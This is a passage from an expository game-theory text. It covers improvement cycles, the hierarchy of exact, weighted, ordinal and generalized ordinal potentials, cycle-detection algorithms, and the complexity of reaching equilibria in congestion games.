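The potentials so far record the size of every gain, but proving that a pure equilibrium exists requires much less information. In the flow diagram of a finite game, a walk can start at any profile and follow arrows for as long as there are any to follow. If the diagram has no directed loop, the walk never visits a profile twice, so it must stop because there are finitely many profiles. It can only stop at a profile with no outgoing arrow, which is a pure equilibrium.

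This argument depends only on which of two strategies a player prefers, for each combination of the others' choices. It doesn't matter whether a player gains 1 or 1,000 by switching, or whether two players measure their payoffs on the same scale. That is why the prisoner's dilemma with 10 in place of 9 keeps its pure equilibrium even though it has no exact potential.

### Three equivalent properties

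An improvement path is a sequence of unilateral deviations in which every deviator gains. An improvement cycle is an improvement path that returns to its starting profile, or equivalently a directed loop in the flow diagram. A generalized ordinal potential is a function $P$ on profiles that rises whenever the deviator gains. It therefore falls whenever the deviator loses, because the reverse move is a gain. If the deviator's payoff stays the same, $P$ can rise, fall or stay the same.

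Monderer and Shapley's Lemma 2.5 states that these properties of a finite game are equivalent:

- The game has no improvement cycle.
- Every improvement path ends (the finite improvement property).
- The game has a generalized ordinal potential.

A generalized ordinal potential rises with every move on an improvement path, so a game that has one has no improvement cycles. In a finite game without improvement cycles, no improvement path can repeat a profile, so every path ends.

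It remains to build a potential for a game in which every path ends. Milchtaich does it by counting moves. Let

$$P(s)=-(\text{the number of moves on the longest improvement path that starts at }s).$$

No path repeats a profile, so no path has more moves than there are profiles, and a longest path exists. Suppose a player gains by moving from $s$ to $t$. Putting this move in front of the longest path from $t$ gives a path from $s$ with one more move. The longest path from $s$ is therefore at least one move longer than the longest path from $t$, so $P(t)\ge P(s)+1$.

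We can compare this function with the exact potential in the game where three drivers choose between road A, which costs each driver $2x$, and road B, which costs each driver $x+3$.

| Drivers on A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact potential (minus Rosenthal's function) | −15 | −11 | −10 | −12 |
| Minus the longest improvement path | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Both functions rise with every profitable switch. The second does not record the size of the gains, so it has the same value with one driver on A as with three. It equals 0 at every pure equilibrium and is negative at every other profile. Its maximizers are therefore exactly the pure equilibria, but it does not indicate which of them is more likely.

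### Games in which players move in turn

Congestion games have no improvement cycles because they have an exact potential. Some games are acyclic for a reason unrelated to the sizes of payoff changes. According to Milchtaich, Kukushkin proved in 1999 that a finite game in which players act in turn and see all earlier moves has no improvement cycle if each player has only one decision point in the game tree.

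To prove this, suppose there were an improvement cycle. Among the players who switch during it, pick one whose decision point has no other switching player's point below it in the tree. Play must reach that point whenever this player switches, since otherwise the switch would not change their payoff. Their payoff from each action there depends only on actions further down, which nobody changes during the cycle. Each switch therefore takes them to an action that yields strictly more than the last, so they can never return to the action they started with, as a cycle requires.

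The theorem can fail if a player has two decision points. Suppose player 1 goes left or right and player 2 then responds, with a separate plan for each case. When player 2 improves the plan for the case that has arisen, they can also worsen the plan for the other case without lowering their own payoff. Player 1 may then gain by switching sides, after which player 2 improves the plan for the new side and worsens the plan for the old one. Milchtaich gives a game of this kind in which the players' improvements form a cycle of four moves.

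### A pure equilibrium beside a cycle

A game can have both a pure equilibrium and an improvement cycle, so the absence of cycles is sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary. One example is matching pennies with a third strategy, "pass", where both players get −2 if exactly one passes and 0 if both pass.

| | Heads | Tails | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −2, −2 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −2, −2 |
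| **Pass** | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | 0, 0 |

Both players passing is a pure equilibrium, because either would lose 2 by switching, and it is the only one. The four profiles of ordinary matching pennies still form a cycle of profitable moves. Neither player wants to leave the cycle by passing, because the worst payoff inside it is −1 and passing alone gives −2. If both players start with heads or tails, profitable moves therefore never lead to the equilibrium.

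Deleting strategies removes profiles and arrows but never adds an arrow, so every subgame of an acyclic game is acyclic and has a pure equilibrium. The converse of this stronger statement is false too. Milchtaich gives a game with three players and two strategies each that has exactly one pure equilibrium in every subgame but still has an improvement cycle.

Here is a game with the same properties. Three people sit in a circle, and each has a hand up or down. Each prefers to have it up, except when the neighbour on the left has a hand down and the neighbour on the right has a hand up. All hands up is the only equilibrium. Now let only the first person have a hand up, and write this as 100, with the second person to the right of the first. The following moves are all profitable:

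$$100\to110\to010\to011\to001\to101\to100.$$

From 110, the third person could also have raised a hand and ended the game at 111. So this cycle has a way out, unlike the one in the pennies game. The next section covers games where only some paths end.

### From exact to generalized ordinal potentials

Two other kinds of potential fall between the exact and the generalized ordinal potential. The table gives the requirement on $P$ when player $i$ deviates from $s$ to $t$.

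| Potential | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Exact | $u_i(t)-u_i(s)=P(t)-P(s)$ |
| Weighted | $u_i(t)-u_i(s)=w_i\,[P(t)-P(s)]$, with a fixed $w_i>0$ for each player |
| Ordinal | $u_i(t)>u_i(s)$ if and only if $P(t)>P(s)$ |
| Generalized ordinal | if $u_i(t)>u_i(s)$, then $P(t)>P(s)$ |

An exact potential is a weighted potential with all weights equal to 1, and each requirement implies the one below it. Each converse fails for some two-by-two game.

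**Weighted but not exact.** In this game the players want to coordinate, and they disagree about where.

| Payoffs | L | R | | $15P$ | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | | **T** | 10 | 7 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 | | **B** | 0 | 12 |

The relative payoff $u_2-u_1$ is −1 at (T,L), 3 at (B,R) and 0 elsewhere, so the loop sum is 2 and the game has no exact potential. But it has a weighted potential $P$, with weights 3 for the row player and 5 for the column player. The values on the right are those of $P$ multiplied by 15 to clear the fractions. For instance, moving from (B,L) to (T,L) raises $P$ by 10/15, and the row player gains three times that, which is 2. Moving from (B,L) to (B,R) raises $P$ by 12/15, and the column player gains five times that, which is 4.

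Dividing each player's payoffs by their weight turns a weighted potential game into an exact potential game. For two players, Sandholm's method removes the row and column averages from each player's payoff matrix, and the game has a weighted potential if and only if one of the resulting matrices is a positive multiple of the other. Here the entries are ±0.75 for the row player and ±1.25 for the column player, a ratio of 3 to 5. With more players, the four-cycle conditions become linear equations in the unknowns $1/w_i$, and the game has a weighted potential if and only if these equations have a solution in which every unknown is positive.

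**Ordinal but not weighted.** Change the column player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that confessing is still always better, but by different amounts.

| | Confess | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Confess** | 1, 3 | 9, 0 |
| **Silent** | 0, 7 | 6, 6 |

Each player gains by confessing whatever the other does, so the number of players who confess is an ordinal potential. A weighted potential $P$ with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ would have to rise by the same amount along both routes from mutual silence to mutual confession. If the row player confesses first, both gains are 3, so $P$ must rise by $3/w_1+3/w_2$. If the column player confesses first, both gains are 1, so $P$ must rise by $1/w_1+1/w_2$. The first rise is three times the second for any weights, so no weighted potential exists.

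**Generalized ordinal but not ordinal.** Monderer and Shapley separate the last two with this game.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **B** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

The only profitable moves are from (T,L) to (B,L), from (B,L) to (B,R), and from (B,R) to (T,R). Every improvement path is therefore finite, and assigning $-3,-2,-1,0$ to these four profiles in order gives a generalized ordinal potential. The column player is indifferent between (T,L) and (T,R), so an ordinal potential would have to take the same value at both. It would also have to increase with each of the three moves from (T,L) to (T,R), so no ordinal potential exists.

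The gap in this last example comes entirely from the tie. If no player is ever indifferent between two strategies, every edge of the deviation graph has an arrow in one direction. A function that increases along every arrow must then decrease when a deviation goes against one, so every generalized ordinal potential is an ordinal potential.

Ties also affect whether a potential identifies every pure equilibrium. With an exact or ordinal potential, the pure equilibria are exactly the profiles from which no single player can raise $P$. With a generalized ordinal potential, such profiles are still equilibria, but there may be others. Voorneveld gives the example of a game in which everyone always gets 0. Any function is a generalized ordinal potential for this game, and every profile is an equilibrium, including those from which a player could raise the function.

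### The test for an ordinal potential

A weak improvement cycle is a closed walk through the deviation graph on which no gain is negative and at least one is positive. *A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games* (Voorneveld and Norde, 1996) shows that a finite game has an ordinal potential if and only if it has no such cycle. This condition separates games with an ordinal potential from those with only a generalized one.

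It is easy to show that a game with an ordinal potential has no weak improvement cycle. Along such a cycle, the potential would stay the same whenever the deviating player's payoff is unchanged and rise whenever it increases. The potential would then be higher at the end of the cycle than at the start, which is impossible because both are the same profile.

For the other direction, suppose there is no weak improvement cycle. Two profiles belong to the same group if moves that never have a negative gain lead from each to the other. Any such move inside a group lies on a closed walk of such moves, so its gain must be zero. Ties run both ways, so they only join profiles in the same group, and every move between groups has a gain or a loss. An arrow runs from one group to another when a move from the first to the second has a gain. The arrows cannot form a loop, since the groups on it would have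 been one group. Each group's value is minus the length of the longest path of arrows leaving it, as in Milchtaich's construction. This function is constant on ties and rises with every gain.

In Monderer and Shapley's game above, the three profitable moves and the tie form a closed walk through all four profiles. The profiles therefore fall into a single group, which contains gains of 1, 1 and 2, so the test correctly rejects an ordinal potential.

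If $P$ is an ordinal potential for a game, then the game in which every player receives $P$ has the same arrows and ties as the original, and $P$ is an exact potential for it. So a game has an ordinal potential if and only if some exact potential game has the same flow diagram and ties.

Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The graph structure of two-player games*, combine this with a similar result for zero-sum games. Leaving ties aside, a two-player game shares its flow diagram with a zero-sum game if and only if reversing all of one player's arrows leaves no directed loop. Matching pennies meets this condition, because reversing the column player's arrows produces a coordination game. If a game shares its diagram with both a zero-sum game and a potential game, as the prisoner's dilemma does, then repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies leaves a single profile.

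### Running the tests on a computer

The search for an improvement cycle starts by removing all profiles that have no outgoing arrows, which are the pure equilibria, along with the arrows that lead to them. It then removes every profile that has no outgoing arrows left, and repeats. If all profiles disappear, the game has no improvement cycle. If the procedure stalls, each remaining profile has an arrow to another remaining one. Following these arrows eventually leads back to a profile already visited, which completes an improvement cycle.

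This is a topological sort, which orders the points of a graph so that all the arrows lead the same way. It also produces the potential. Profiles removed in the first round have $P=0$, those removed in the second have $P=-1$, and so on, as in Milchtaich's construction. In the pennies game with a third strategy, the first round removes the profile where both players pass, and then the procedure stops with eight profiles left. A profile where only one player passes stays because the other player can do better by passing too, or the passer can do better by entering the pennies game.

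For an ordinal potential, Lakheshar and Rezagholi keep each tie in the graph as arrows in both directions and find the graph's strongly connected components, which are the groups in the proof above. The game has an ordinal potential if and only if no move inside a component has a positive gain. If it has one, sorting the components gives the potential. Standard algorithms find and sort the components in time proportional to the number of points plus the number of arrows.

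The difficulty is the size of the graph, which has $k^n$ profiles for $n$ players with $k$ strategies each. Lakheshar and Rezagholi put the running time at the same order, but this undercounts the edges, which number $n(k-1)k^n$ counting both directions. The graph is manageable for ten players with three strategies each, but twenty such players give about 3.5 billion profiles and 70 billion edges, even counting each edge only once. The payoff table grows almost as fast, so the test is efficient for a game already written out in full, but it is of little help with a large congestion game, whose payoff table nobody would write out.

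If there are no ties, one can leave out most arrows when players have many strategies. For each combination of the others' choices, one ranks the player's strategies by payoff and keeps only the arrow from each strategy to the next better one. A chain of kept arrows connects the same two strategies as any arrow left out, so the reduced graph still has a cycle if the full graph has one, and the longest path is unchanged. This reduces a 10×10 game from 900 arrows to 180.

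Checking four-cycles is not enough to rule out improvement cycles, so the shortcut that sped up the exact test is not available here. The game with three roads and player-specific payoffs from the previous section has an improvement cycle of six moves, but none of its nine four-cycles is an improvement cycle. A shorter cycle could arise only when both players are limited to roads 1 and 2, and there each player wants to avoid the other, so improving moves lead to one of two equilibria. The proof for exact potentials swapped neighbouring moves without changing the total gain. That swap does not work here because only the signs of the gains matter, and swapping two profitable moves may turn one of them into a loss.

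### How common are acyclic games?

Random payoffs from a continuous distribution almost never produce an exact potential, but in the smallest games they often produce an ordinal one. A 2×2 game has four edges, and each is equally likely to point in either direction, so there are 16 equally likely diagrams. Only two of them contain a cycle, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, so seven out of eight random 2×2 games have an ordinal potential.

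Acyclicity becomes rare as random games grow. A 10×10 table splits into 25 separate 2×2 blocks with independent payoffs. The probability that none of them is a cycle is $(7/8)^{25}$, or about 3.5%, which is an upper bound on the probability that the whole game has no cycle. With ten players and two strategies each, there are 256 blocks, and the bound is below $2\times10^{-15}$. In a large game, then, acyclicity is almost as strong a sign of structure in the payoffs as an exact potential is, though the structure can be much looser.

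### Infinitely many strategies

The three properties are no longer equivalent when strategy sets are infinite. The earlier game in which one player picks a whole number and receives it as a payoff has a potential and no improvement cycle, but its improvement paths can continue forever.

If a game has no improvement cycles and countably many profiles, numbered $1,2,3,\dots$, it still has a generalized ordinal potential. Let $P(s)$ be the sum of $2^{-m}$ over all profiles $m$ from which some improvement path leads to $s$. If a player gains by moving from $s$ to $t$, every profile that leads to $s$ also leads to $t$. The profile $s$ also leads to $t$, but it does not lead to itself, because a path from $s$ back to $s$ would be a cycle. So $P$ rises by at least the term for $s$.

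Uncountable strategy sets can defeat every potential. Suppose player 1 picks 0 or 1 and player 2 picks any real number $y$ and receives $y$. Player 1 prefers 0 when $y$ is rational and 1 when $y$ is irrational. There is no improvement cycle, since player 2 only ever increases $y$, and at a given $y$ player 1 only ever switches one way. Take two irrational numbers $y<y'$ and a rational $z$ between them. The moves

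$$(0,y)\to(1,y)\to(1,z)\to(0,z)\to(0,y')$$

are all profitable. A generalized ordinal potential would therefore have $P(0,y)<P(1,y)<P(0,y')$. So each irrational $y$ would have its own interval, from $P(0,y)$ to $P(1,y)$, and no two of these intervals would overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, but there are more irrational numbers than rational ones, so there are not enough to go round.

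For this reason Voorneveld and Norde add an order condition to their theorem when strategy sets are infinite. The condition ensures that the ordering of the profiles can be represented by real numbers, and it holds automatically when the strategy sets are countable. In *A potential approach for ordinal games*, Norde and Patrone (2003) remove the condition by letting the potential be a preorder, a ranking of profiles that allows ties and need not correspond to real numbers. Voorneveld and Norde's counterexample has a potential in this sense.

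For proving that an equilibrium exists, the numbers turn out to be unnecessary even in infinite games, provided that the payoffs are continuous. Kukushkin (2010), in *On continuous ordinal potential games*, proves that a game with compact strategy sets, continuous payoffs and no finite improvement cycle has a pure equilibrium. (His continuity assumption is slightly weaker.) The proof of existence brings the problem back to the finite case:

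1. Suppose there is no equilibrium. Then at every profile some player has a better strategy, and by continuity the same strategy also improves that player's payoff at all nearby profiles.
2. Because the set of profiles is compact, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it. So there is a finite list of strategies that contains a profitable move for someone at every profile.
3. Start anywhere and keep choosing profitable moves from the list. Apart from their starting strategies, players only use strategies on the list, so they must eventually repeat a profile. This is an improvement cycle, contrary to the assumption.

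The theorem covers the earlier game on the unit square, where maximising a potential could not find the equilibrium.

The theorem needs to rule out cycles of all profitable moves, not only of best replies. In Kukushkin's example, two players each pick a point on a circle. Player 1 wants to be where player 2 is, and player 2 wants to be a fixed angle further round than player 1. If that angle is an irrational fraction of the full circle, a sequence of best replies never returns to the same profile. The game still has no equilibrium, because the players' aims are incompatible.

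### Cournot markets with curved demand

With curved demand, a Cournot market has no exact potential, but Monderer and Shapley give an ordinal one for any demand function, provided that all firms have the same constant unit cost $c$ and produce positive quantities. Firm $i$ earns $u_i=q_i(\Pi(Q)-c)$, where $\Pi(Q)$ is the price at total output $Q$. The ordinal potential is

$$P(q)=q_1q_2\cdots q_n\,(\Pi(Q)-c).$$

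$P$ is firm $i$'s profit multiplied by the other firms' quantities. That multiplier is positive and firm $i$ cannot change it, so $P$ rises exactly when firm $i$'s profit does. The quantities must be positive because if some other firm produced nothing, $P$ would be 0 whatever firm $i$ did.

For example, suppose two firms produce at no cost and sell at the price $32-Q^2$. Then $P=q_1q_2(32-Q^2)$. For a given total $Q$, the product $q_1q_2$ is largest when the firms produce equal amounts, which leaves $\tfrac14Q^2(32-Q^2)$ to maximise. The maximum is at $Q=4$, where each firm produces 2 units, the price is 16, and each firm earns 32. Each firm's marginal profit is then $32-Q^2-2q_iQ=32-16-16=0$, as equilibrium requires.

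The multiplier differs between firms and changes with the firms' outputs, so no fixed weights could replace it. The formula also fails when firms have different costs, because $\Pi(Q)-c$ is then no longer a common factor of all profits.

### Smooth games

When payoffs are smooth, one can test for an exact potential by checking whether the cross-derivatives agree. Monderer and Shapley wrote in 1996 that they knew of no useful counterpart for ordinal potentials. *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games* (Ewerhart, 2017) provides a partial one by examining when a very small improvement cycle exists around an equilibrium. A game with such a cycle has no generalized ordinal potential, and therefore no ordinal potential.

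Suppose that player 1 picks $x$ and player 2 picks $y$, both between −1 and 1, and that they receive $-(x-y)^2$ and $-(x+y)^2$. Player 1 wants to match $y$ and player 2 wants to match $-x$, so the only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. For any small $a$, the players can move round the square

$$(a,a)\to(a,-a)\to(-a,-a)\to(-a,a)\to(a,a),$$

and each mover gains $4a^2$. This is matching pennies at an arbitrarily small scale. It arises because player 1's best reply rises with $y$ while player 2's falls with $x$.

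Ewerhart's first condition excludes such cases. It concerns equilibria that lie away from the edges of the strategy sets and at which each player's payoff curves strictly downward in their own strategy. If the game has a generalized ordinal potential, the slopes of any two players' best replies to each other can't have opposite signs at such an equilibrium. Either both players raise their strategies when the other does, or both lower them, or at least one doesn't react to first order.

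With three or more players there is a second condition, and it is an equation. At an interior equilibrium $x^*$, if the cross-derivatives are not zero, there must be positive weights $w_i$ such that

$$w_i\,\frac{\partial^2u_i}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}(x^*)=w_j\,\frac{\partial^2u_j}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}(x^*)\quad\text{for all }i\ne j.$$

A weighted potential requires this at every profile, with the same weights throughout. A generalized ordinal potential requires it only at interior equilibria, and the weights may differ from one equilibrium to another. Write $a_{ij}$ for the cross-derivative of player $i$'s payoff with respect to $x_i$ and $x_j$. For three players, multiplying the equations together eliminates the weights and leaves

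$$a_{12}\,a_{23}\,a_{31}=a_{21}\,a_{32}\,a_{13}.$$

So incentives have to be equally strong in both directions round the three players, and agreement in sign is not enough. Let three players in a circle each choose a number between −1 and 1, and let each receive

$$u_i=x_i\,(2x_{i+1}+x_{i-1})-4x_i^2,$$

where $i+1$ and $i-1$ are the next and the previous player. Everyone wants to raise their number when anyone else does, so the first condition holds. But the left-hand product is $2\cdot2\cdot2=8$ and the right-hand one is $1\cdot1\cdot1=1$. There is indeed an improvement cycle. If all numbers are 1 or −1 and a player's two neighbours disagree, the player gains 2 by switching to the sign of the next one. From $(1,-1,-1)$, the third player switches, then the first, then the second, and after each has switched twice they are back where they began.

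If we fix any one player's number, the remaining two-player game has a weighted potential, because its two cross-derivatives, 2 and 1, are constant and have the same sign. For exact potentials, testing every two-player game obtained by fixing the other players' strategies was sufficient. The example shows that this test is not sufficient for weighted or ordinal potentials.

The proviso about zero cross-derivatives is necessary. Suppose two players receive $-(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $-(x_1+x_2)^6$. Both want the sum to be as close to zero as possible, so $-(x_1+x_2)^2$ is an ordinal potential. The sum is zero at an equilibrium, so the first player's payoff has cross-derivative −2 there and the second's has 0, and no positive weights can make them equal.

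Ewerhart's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a game to have an ordinal potential, since they only concern the neighbourhood of certain profiles and a cycle may lie elsewhere. Arefizadeh and colleagues give sufficient conditions for games in which each player minimises a strictly or strongly convex cost. For smooth games that neither result settles, one still has to find a potential or a cycle by hand.

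## Reaching an equilibrium by one change at a time

Players can reach a pure equilibrium without knowing the potential, or even that one exists. From any starting profile, one player who can gain by switching strategies does so, and this repeats until nobody can gain. In the better-reply version, the mover may switch to any strategy that raises their payoff. In the best-reply version, the mover switches to one that gives the highest payoff. Players can move in a fixed order or be picked at random. In a finite game without improvement cycles, every version stops, and it can only stop at a pure equilibrium.

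To follow this procedure, each player needs to know only their own payoffs and the other players' current actions, and does not have to look ahead.

### Why the players take turns

Suppose two people want to meet at either a café or a station. Each gets 1 if they choose the same place and 0 otherwise, and this common payoff is also the potential. They start in different places. If only one moves, they meet, but if both move at once, they swap places and miss each other again, and this can repeat forever.

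The first person's move raises the potential by 1. The second person's move then lowers it by 1, because the second person chose it in response to the first person's old position. Each person would gain by moving alone, but the two moves together leave the potential unchanged.

Larger groups can do worse. In the earlier example, 100 drivers choose between two roads. With $x$ users, road A costs each driver $2x$ and road B costs each driver $x+3$. If all of them are on B, each pays 103 but would pay 2 by switching alone. If they all switch at once, each pays 200 but would pay 4 by returning to B alone, so they all switch back. At the equilibrium, nobody pays more than 69.

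A little randomness solves the meeting problem. If each person tosses a coin to decide whether to move, the probability that exactly one of them moves is one half, so they meet after two rounds on average.

### Counting the steps

If a finite game has an exact potential $P$, every profitable move raises $P$ by the mover's gain. Let $\delta$ be the smallest positive gain in the game. Then no improvement path has more than

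$$\frac{\max P-\min P}{\delta}$$

moves. With three drivers on the same two roads, Rosenthal's function lies between 10 and 15 and the smallest gain is 1, so the bound is 5 moves. The longest path has 2.

For a congestion game with $n$ players, $m$ resources and whole-number costs from 0 to $C$, Rosenthal's function lies between 0 and $nmC$, so the players make at most $nmC$ moves. If each strategy is a single resource, they also make at most $n^2m$ moves, whatever the value of $C$. In that case a player choosing between strategies compares just two costs, so we can replace each of the $nm$ possible costs by its rank among them without changing any comparison. The new costs are at most $nm$ and each player incurs only one of them, so Rosenthal's function is at most $n^2m$.

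Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Priority Coordination Games*, find an even smaller bound for a game that has no exact potential. $N$ drivers at a junction without signals each announce one of $K$ priority levels. Higher levels go first, and a fixed rule settles ties. Each driver wants as few vehicles as possible on crossing paths to go before them. Raising one's level never increases that number, so lowering it never helps, and every profitable move raises the sum of the levels by at least 1. The sum can't exceed $N(K-1)$, so no improvement path is longer than that. With eight vehicles and three levels, the bound is 16 moves in a game with 6,561 profiles.

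The bound fails if drivers also make moves that gain them nothing. Suppose there are two drivers and two levels, 0 and 1, and the first driver wins ties. Both start at 0. The second moves to 1 to get ahead, and the first moves to 1 to win the tie. The second is now behind at either level, so they lose nothing by dropping back to 0. The first is then ahead at either level, so they lose nothing by dropping back too. All four moves are best replies, and they return the drivers to where they began.

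At the other extreme, some games force the players through a large share of all profiles. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, build such games from a puzzle called the snake in the box. With two strategies per player, the profiles are the corners of a cube in $n$ dimensions. A snake is a path along the edges in which no corner is next to any other corner of the path, apart from the ones just before and just after it. For three players, one snake is

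$$000\to001\to011\to111\to110.$$

Suppose each player's payoff is the profile's position on the snake, here from 1 to 5, or 0 if the profile is off the snake. From any profile on the snake except the last, the only profitable move is to the next one, so best replies, better replies and random orders of play all take the same route. In 1969 A. A. Evdokimov proved that the length of the longest snake grows in proportion to $2^n$, so the number of moves does too.

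### When each step is easy but the whole is not

The payoff table of the snake game is as long as the path, so a computer could find the best profile by reading the table about as quickly as by following the path. Long paths matter more in games with short descriptions, such as congestion games. A cost of a billion takes only ten digits to write down, so $C$ in the bound $nmC$ can be exponentially large in the length of the description.

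Each step remains easy to compute. A driver in a road network may have exponentially many routes, but finding the best one, given everyone else's routes, is a shortest-path problem. David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the class PLS, for polynomial local search, in 1988 to cover problems of this kind. A problem in PLS has a set of candidate solutions, each with a cost and a list of neighbours, and the task is to find a candidate with no lower-cost neighbour. There must be fast algorithms for producing a first candidate, computing costs, and finding a lower-cost neighbour or confirming that none exists. In a congestion game, the candidates are the strategy profiles, the cost is Rosenthal's function, and the neighbours of a profile are those one unilateral deviation away.

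A solver can find a local optimum without following the chain of improvements. But nobody has found an algorithm for any PLS-complete problem whose running time is bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input. A problem is PLS-complete if such an algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PLS.

PLS-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) uses the fact that a PLS problem cannot be NP-hard unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. A local optimum is quick to check, so if local optima settled NP-hard questions, they would serve as short proofs of "no" answers as well as "yes" answers.

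### Which congestion games are hard

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, separated the easy cases from the hard ones among congestion games whose costs never fall as use increases. They gave the fast algorithm mentioned earlier for road networks where all drivers share a start and a destination. It minimises Rosenthal's function directly instead of following a chain of improvements.

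In their example, three drivers go from S to T through the intermediate points X and Y. The table gives the delay per driver on each road.

| Road | 1 driver | 2 drivers | 3 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The algorithm replaces each road with three lanes that hold one driver each and have the three costs in that road's row. It then finds the minimum-cost way to send three drivers from S to T, which is a standard minimum-cost flow problem. The lanes with lower costs fill first, so the total cost of the lanes in use is Rosenthal's function. The minimum-cost flow sends two drivers through X and one through Y, with a total cost of $(2+3)+(2+3)+4+1=15$. Each driver through X has a cost of 6 and the one through Y has a cost of 5, and no driver can lower their own cost by switching routes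 alone.

Better replies also reach an equilibrium here. With one driver on each of the routes SXYT, SXT and SYT, the function is 18. The driver on SYT pays 9 and switches to SXT for 8, which lowers the function to 17. The driver on SXYT then pays 7 and switches to SYT for 5, which lowers it to 15.

Fabrikant and colleagues proved that the problem is PLS-complete for the other kinds of congestion game they considered: networks in which drivers have different starts and destinations, and games with arbitrary sets of resources, even if all players have the same strategies. For arbitrary sets, the proof starts from a problem already known to be PLS-complete. Each person in a crowd picks red or blue, and some trios of people have weights. The task is to find a colouring in which no one person can lower the total weight of the single-coloured trios by changing colour. The proof turns this into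 a congestion game by giving each trio a red resource and a blue one, each with a cost of zero for one or two users and the trio's weight for three. A player who chooses red uses the red resources of all their trios, and likewise for blue. Each player's cost is then the total weight of the single-coloured trios they belong to, so the equilibria are exactly the solutions to the colouring problem.

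We can give all players the same strategies by adding a new resource for each original player and including it in every one of that player's strategies. The new resource has no delay for one user and a very large delay for more than one. Every player can now choose any original player's strategies, but at equilibrium each new resource has exactly one user, who takes the role of the corresponding original player.

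The same constructions show, without any unproved assumption, that some congestion games have profiles from which every improvement path to an equilibrium is exponentially long. Finding an equilibrium that improving moves can reach from a given profile is harder still. This problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

Accepting a small error helps if the error is a fixed amount. Suppose no resource costs more than 1 and players move only when they gain at least $\varepsilon$. Rosenthal's function is at most $nm$, so they stop after at most $nm/\varepsilon$ moves, and nobody can then gain $\varepsilon$ or more. Accepting an error doesn't help if it must be a small share of each player's own cost. Katz-Bassett (2005), in *Complexity of Computing Equilibria*, notes that a fast method can bring the potential within a small percentage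 of a local minimum, but the potential may be far larger than one player's cost. If the potential is a million, a 1% error is 10,000, which puts no useful limit on what a player whose cost is 10 could gain by moving. Alexander Skopalik and Berthold Vöcking proved in 2008 that finding equilibria with this kind of relative error is also PLS-complete.

The same difficulty arises outside congestion games. Fabrikant and colleagues show that any problem in PLS can be written as a game whose potential matches the direction of each player's gain but not necessarily its size. *Compensation Design* (2026) gives a recent example, a game in which each agent decides whether to join a group. The game's improvement paths can be exponentially long in the number of agents, and finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete.

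### Whether mixing makes it easier

A pure equilibrium is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies, so finding any equilibrium, pure or mixed, can't be harder than finding a pure one. It might be easier, since there are more equilibria to find. For general games the problem belongs to the class PPAD, which covers searches for fixed points like the one in Nash's proof. For congestion games it belongs to both PPAD and PLS.

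*Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a congestion game, pure or mixed, is complete for the problems that lie in both PPAD and PLS. Most researchers think neither class contains the other, so this is probably easier than finding a pure equilibrium, though it probably still has no fast algorithm. The hardness applies to exact or extremely precise equilibria. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, gradient ascent on the expected potential finds a rough equilibrium quickly.

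The proof used games in which five players interact at a time and strategies need not be routes through a network. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) shows that neither feature is needed for this result. The problem remains complete for the same class in road networks where each road's delay is proportional to its number of users, provided that drivers may have different starts and destinations. It also remains complete when each player has two strategies and plays a common-payoff game with each neighbour.

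In the second kind of game, the expected potential contains products of two different players' probabilities but never the square of one. An equilibrium is a point where changing any one probability gives no first-order improvement. Earlier work had shown that finding such points is hard for functions with squares. Replacing $z^2$ with $xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are two copies of $z$, is not enough to extend this result, because a function without squares always has a solution in which every variable is 0 or 1, and the original function may have none. The reduction therefore adds control variables and builds a second problem into the same potential. If any control variable is fractional in a solution, the copies must agree, so the solution also solves the original problem. If all the controls are 0 or 1, they give a solution to the second problem, which in turn gives a solution to the original.

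### When only some paths end

In the games discussed so far, every improvement path ends, though it may take very long. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every profile, at least one improvement path leads to a pure equilibrium. Other improvement paths may cycle.

In the last section, three people in a circle each preferred a raised hand, except when their left neighbour's hand was down and their right neighbour's was up. The game has an improvement cycle, but it is weakly acyclic because at every profile except the equilibrium, where all hands are up, someone gains by raising a hand. If nobody lowers a hand, any improvement path reaches the equilibrium in at most three moves.

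Milchtaich, in the 2026 paper, calls an agreement of this kind a priority rule. It forbids some profitable moves, but at every profile that is not an equilibrium it leaves at least one. He proves that a game is weakly acyclic if and only if some priority rule has no cycles. If such a rule exists, following it from any profile must end at an equilibrium. Conversely, suppose that every profile has a path to an equilibrium, and let

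$$P(s)=-(\text{the number of moves on the shortest improvement path from }s\text{ to an equilibrium}).$$

If players make only the profitable moves that raise $P$, play cannot cycle, because $P$ rises at every step. It also cannot stop before reaching an equilibrium, because the first move on a shortest path to an equilibrium always raises $P$. Milchtaich calls such a function a weak potential because at each profile that isn't an equilibrium, at least one profitable move raises it, whereas every profitable move raises an ordinary potential. For the people in the circle, $P$ is the number of raised hands minus 3.

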